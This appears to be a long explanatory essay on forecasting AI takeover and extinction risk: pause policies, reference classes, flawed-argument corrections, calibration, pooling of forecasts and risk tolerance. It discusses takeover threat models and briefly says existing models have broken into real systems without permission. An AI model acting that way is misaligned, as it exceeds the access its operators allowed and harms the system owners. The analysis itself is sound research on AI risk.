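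A delay's effect on a forecast for 2030 depends on how fast the yearly risk is rising. In the earlier example, the yearly risks from 2027 to 2030 are 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, for a combined risk of 33%. The table shows how much of that total remains by 2030 if a delay simply moves all of the risk later. The yearly risks and the two longest delays are invented. The other delays are based on Lifland's estimates, and those for the two waiting periods use his estimates of the delay to white-collar automation.

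| Policy | Delay | Takeover risk by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.0% |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 32.9% |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 31.8% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 26–28% |
| Longer pause | 1 year | 16% |
| Longer pause | 2 years | 7% |

A one-year pause halves this forecast because it pushes the most dangerous year past the deadline. If developers then carried on as before, an eventual takeover would be no less likely. If they instead spent the year on safety work that halved the risk in each later year, the probability of a takeover by the end of 2030 would fall to about 8%, and the risk after 2030 would fall too.

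In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, writes that three things determine whether developers can build advanced AI safely: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous a new system would be, and the ability to hold back development. The three support one another, since developers who can't measure the danger won't know when to pause, and a pause without useful research only postpones the problem.

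The benefit of a pause also depends on who takes part. If the leading companies paused for a year but a competitor was only six months behind, the most advanced AI would arrive at most six months late, and the forecaster's total would be about 25% instead of 16%. The competitor might also be less careful. Amodei makes a similar argument against stopping development, which is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also considers a pause infeasible and believes companies can build AI safely.

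Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so they conclude that the two countries would probably need an agreement. They favour pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as its lead allowed.

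Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, although he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty later. Christiano admits that few people share his wish to halt work on algorithms immediately, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

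## Whether very small probabilities can be trusted

The typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. The low figure has some basis, since killing everyone within eight years would be very hard. But a forecaster needs much stronger reasons to say one in a million than to say 1%. Some of the reasons for the low figure also don't apply to a takeover that leaves people alive.

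### Reasons for saying one in a million

The simplest reason is that nothing like it has ever happened. A standard way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n years, and the forecaster began with no idea of its yearly chance, the probability that it happens at least once in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years without taking over, so the rule gives 4 ÷ 85, or 4.7%, for the next four years. Counting the roughly 300,000 years of human existence instead gives about 0.0013%. A probability of one in a million would require a record of about four million years without a takeover.

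Choosing between 80 years and 300,000 means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. In the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used. The choice between 80 and 300,000 years changes the estimate about 3,500-fold. Forecasters have also used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

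Data about AI itself have a similar problem. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

Extinction risk is also harder to estimate from the past, because nobody could have observed a past human extinction. Suppose 1,000 planets each have an intelligent species. Half the planets are safe, and on the other half 99% of the species die out. All the surviving species, including the five on dangerous planets, find an unbroken record of survival. Some philosophers conclude that the record is uninformative, since any species able to read it would find the same thing. Others answer that 500 of the 505 surviving species live on safe planets, so survival is evidence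 of safety. The dispute matters less for a takeover, which people could live through and remember. For both extinction and takeover, a history without advanced AI is poor evidence of how dangerous it would be.

The short deadline is a better reason for a low number. The superforecasters in effect gave AGI by 2030 only a 1% chance. If only AGI could cause extinction, their one-in-a-million forecast implies a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2030 given AGI by then. Yet their median for extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070, was 1%. They apparently thought AGI would probably arrive too late and that, even if it didn't, there would be little time left to kill everyone. Fast AI progress has weakened the first reason. The second is much weaker for a takeover, which wouldn't require killing everyone.

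Some low estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of many steps, which gives too low a result if the forecaster judges the later steps without assuming the earlier ones have happened. Listing separate routes to an outcome can also make it seem too unlikely. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 1% chance each add up to 10%, but a reader may remember only that each route was improbable. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every path to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a few people with extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Most forecasters may therefore be unaffected, but the lowest estimates deserve some suspicion.

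Finally, every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident prophets. But if 100 such predictions had failed, Laplace's rule would still give the next one about a 1% chance. Most of them also had nothing to do with machines, and a correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to record it. Failed predictions of imminent AGI are more relevant, but the superforecasters made the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress.

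### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about its probability is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The argument itself supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it gives one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did. Then

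0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

or about one in ten thousand. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the argument had given one in a billion instead, the total would hardly change.

The table shows how the result depends on the two uncertain inputs when the argument gives one in a million.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
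| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

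An argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model applies the theory badly, or its calculation contains a mistake. In a forecast of AI takeover, the calculation is usually easy. The theory has to explain how training gives AI its goals, and the model has to describe which companies, governments and defences will exist. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the calculation has about a 15% chance of being wrong about at least one of them.

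Even in physics, where theories are far better tested, the chance that an extremely small probability estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports, for example, that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth.

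Allowing for possible mistakes tends to raise an estimate close to zero, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. If an argument gives a 95% chance of takeover, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed, the overall probability is 68%.

A more serious objection is that the forecaster needs a reason to think the event would be reasonably likely if the argument failed. Without one, someone could use the same two 1% figures to argue that an alien invasion has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Similarly, an error in the published odds of a lottery doesn't give your ticket a 1% chance of winning. Forecasters have some such reasons for AI that they lack for aliens, since companies are trying to build systems that could outperform people, and existing models have broken into real systems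 without permission.

The tournament's forecasters may also have already allowed for their own mistakes, in which case applying the formula to their answers would count those mistakes twice. But an estimate of one in a million leaves little room for error, because a forecaster who gives it and admits a 1% chance of having badly misjudged the situation must believe that, even then, the risk is no more than about one in 10,000.

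Two independent arguments can justify more confidence than one. Suppose a forecaster doubts that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 because AGI will arrive later and because an AI could not kill people in remote places, and each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both arguments fail. The argument about remote places doesn't apply to takeover, which could happen without killing everyone, so an equally low takeover forecast needs another strong argument, such as that armies and rival AI systems would stop the attempt.

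### Calibration below 1%

A forecaster's record does little to check such small numbers. Suppose someone gives a 0.01% chance to each of 1,000 independent events whose true chance is 0.1%. The forecasts are ten times too low, but there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, which would make the forecaster look perfect. Testing forecasts of one in a million would take millions of questions.

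Published calibration studies mostly cover more ordinary probabilities. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined 202 Metaculus forecasters but used only their forecasts between 1% and 99%. Events they gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if they could happen only at a fixed time, but 17.1% of the time if they could happen at any point before a deadline, as a takeover could. This is a reason to lower a platform's 25% forecast a little, but it does not show whether a forecast of 0.01% is too high or too low. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI forecasters in simulated worlds, notes that good overall calibration does not carry over well to rare events.

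The usual scoring rules make the problem worse. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives those base rates scores about 0.149 on average. Answering every 5% question perfectly would improve this only to 0.125. A forecaster with no special skill at rare events could get the same score by doing moderately better on the 50% questions.

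Narayanan and Kapoor give a more extreme example, in which one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which forecaster is better with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. Someone can therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks and still have an excellent record.

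Forecasters can also be penalized for giving too low a probability. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite if they give zero to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose numbers near the top of their range. That may be true of ordinary rare events, but the penalty gives forecasters no reason to raise their estimates of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

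Researchers can at least practise on rare events whose frequency they know. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to one in 70,000, close to the correct figure Karger gave of roughly one in 50,000. Karger did not yet know whether such comparisons improve forecasts on average.

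The low figures have some indirect support. Hadshar reports that the 20% of the tournament's AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave extinction by 2030 a median chance of 0.0003%, compared with 0.02% for all the AI experts. But that group was only five people, and being good at guessing what superforecasters think doesn't prove that superforecasters are right.

### Percentages and odds

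The format of a question can greatly change the probability people give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages, and one in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 5% and one in 15 million.

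These people can hardly have had a precise probability in mind, and many may have meant only "very unlikely". In everyday life, percentages mostly describe events that might well happen, whereas odds of one in a million make people think of lotteries. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone trying to express the same mild worry in both formats might therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds.

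The examples probably mattered too. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely ones, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list, according to Rodriguez and Harris. They may have meant that the risk is negligible. At the other extreme, Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called a 15% chance of AI causing extinction the optimistic view.

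When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the two formats on experts or superforecasters. Both groups should be less easily swayed, because they are more used to probabilities and many already had firm views. But even a far smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would become 0.03%. The superforecasters' one in a million is harder to explain this way, because they were answering in percentages.

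### How pooling decides the headline

A group's headline number also depends on the method used to combine the individual answers. Suppose five people forecast 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. The mean, which is the total divided by five, is about 4.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 0.07%. It roughly averages the number of zeros in each person's answer.

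| Rule | Result | If the lowest answer were 1,000 times lower | If the highest answer were 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 4.2% | 4.2% | 16.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.10% |

The same five opinions can therefore be summarized as "less than one in a thousand" or "about one in 24". The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found some answers of exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters, and left them out of its pooled estimates on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident.

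The right rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the five is right and each is equally likely to be that person, the probability of the event is the mean, 4.2%, by the same reasoning as in the formula for flawed arguments. If each forecaster has some useful evidence but makes random errors of scale, such as being ten times too high or too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median is a reasonable choice if the most extreme answers are likely to be careless. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in these estimates, debated whether to use the mean or the geometric mean of odds, which is closely related to the geometric mean and gives 0.08% here. The essay's author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but conceded that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

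This choice has a large effect on the one-in-a-million figure, which is a median. At least one superforecaster in the tournament put extinction from AI by 2030 at about 10%. With fewer than 90 superforecasters answering, that answer alone puts the mean above 0.1%, more than a thousand times the median. The median fairly describes the typical superforecaster's view, but a government that thought any of them might be right would have reason to use a higher number.

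### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these numbers. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic, including inductive and deductive estimates. An inductive estimate extrapolates from similar past events, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the world works. Scientists can make one for asteroid impacts because they can observe thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government decisions.

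That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't make these estimates credible, since nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens were about to land. They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, which a guess doesn't provide.

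Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's own word "negligible" is a forecast, though a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to giving a number when they write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%.

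Vague words for probability can mislead a government. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, a military assessment gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. Its author meant that the odds were not very good, but President Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, *Value of precision*).

Giving a probability as a number, rather than calling it "negligible", also lets people check whether it fits their other beliefs. Hickman imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. The risk must then be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, which shows how easily a tiny probability can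 conflict with a person's other beliefs.

A government that has to act cannot avoid making an implicit forecast. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that allows a company to train a more powerful model is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

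This reply shows that governments need judgements about risk, but not that a particular judgement is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism counts against confident estimates of 0.0001% as well as 50%. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions and therefore leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as they also claim.

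Another reader argued that AI risk has no natural baseline because it comes entirely from human action. An asteroid forecast can leave out human action, and governments can then ask how much a deflection mission would help. But a forecaster may give a low probability of AI takeover because governments will probably regulate AI. Using that number to argue against regulation would remove one of the reasons it was low.

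Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. Karger suggests that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still agree on some measures, such as rules on who is liable for harm. Neither suggestion would settle whether to pause AI development, because the benefits of a pause depend heavily on how large the risk is.

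### What a small probability would justify

A small chance of a large loss can be worth paying to reduce. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,300 lives. At one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 830,000, and at 1% it is 83 million. If a government valued each life at $1 million, eliminating the one-in-a-million risk would be worth $8.3 billion, and reducing it by a tenth would be worth $830 million. The case for a policy therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how much the policy reduces it.

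Governments already spend money on less likely disasters. They pay scientists to study large asteroid impacts, for which Ord and colleagues cite a yearly chance of about one in a billion. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million covered about eight years, so it equals roughly one in eight million a year, more than 100 times the asteroid figure. The superforecasters seem to have accepted this reasoning. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

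Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If extinction by the end of 2030 has a 1% chance, spread evenly over four years, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 400, which is 25 times the intolerable level. If the total chance is 0.01%, the yearly risk is 1 in 40,000, between the two limits. If the total chance is one in a million, the yearly risk is broadly acceptable.

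Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The same British agency has treated an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Reducing that limit in proportion to the number of deaths would give about 1 in 830 billion a year for human extinction. The agency never meant anyone to extend its rule that far. No developer could show that its AI met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit itself.

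In an economic model by Growiec and Prettner, an ideal planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid even a low probability of extinction by AI, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if the risk could not be reduced to zero. The result can reverse if there is no limit to how much better life can become as people grow richer, because a small chance of immense prosperity may then outweigh the danger.

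Philosophers have long worried about decisions that depend on such extreme values. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill 10²⁴ people by magic if you refuse. Even if you put the chance that the stranger can do this at one in 10²⁰, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, so you should pay if you go by expected value alone. Most people think that must be wrong. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but dividing a risk into pieces gets around the threshold. A one-in-a-million risk over four years is less than one in a billion per day, so a developer who ignored anything below one in a billion could ignore every day's risk and never consider the total.

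A one-in-a-million chance is far larger than the chance that the mugger's threat is real. People wear seat belts on short car journeys, where the risk of dying is typically lower than one in a million. The mugging problem arises when someone counts all the people who might live in the distant future, because extinction could then outweigh every other concern however unlikely it was. An estimate that counts only people now alive avoids this problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also points out that the objection hardly applies to AI as long as many people raising the alarm claim probabilities that are far from tiny.
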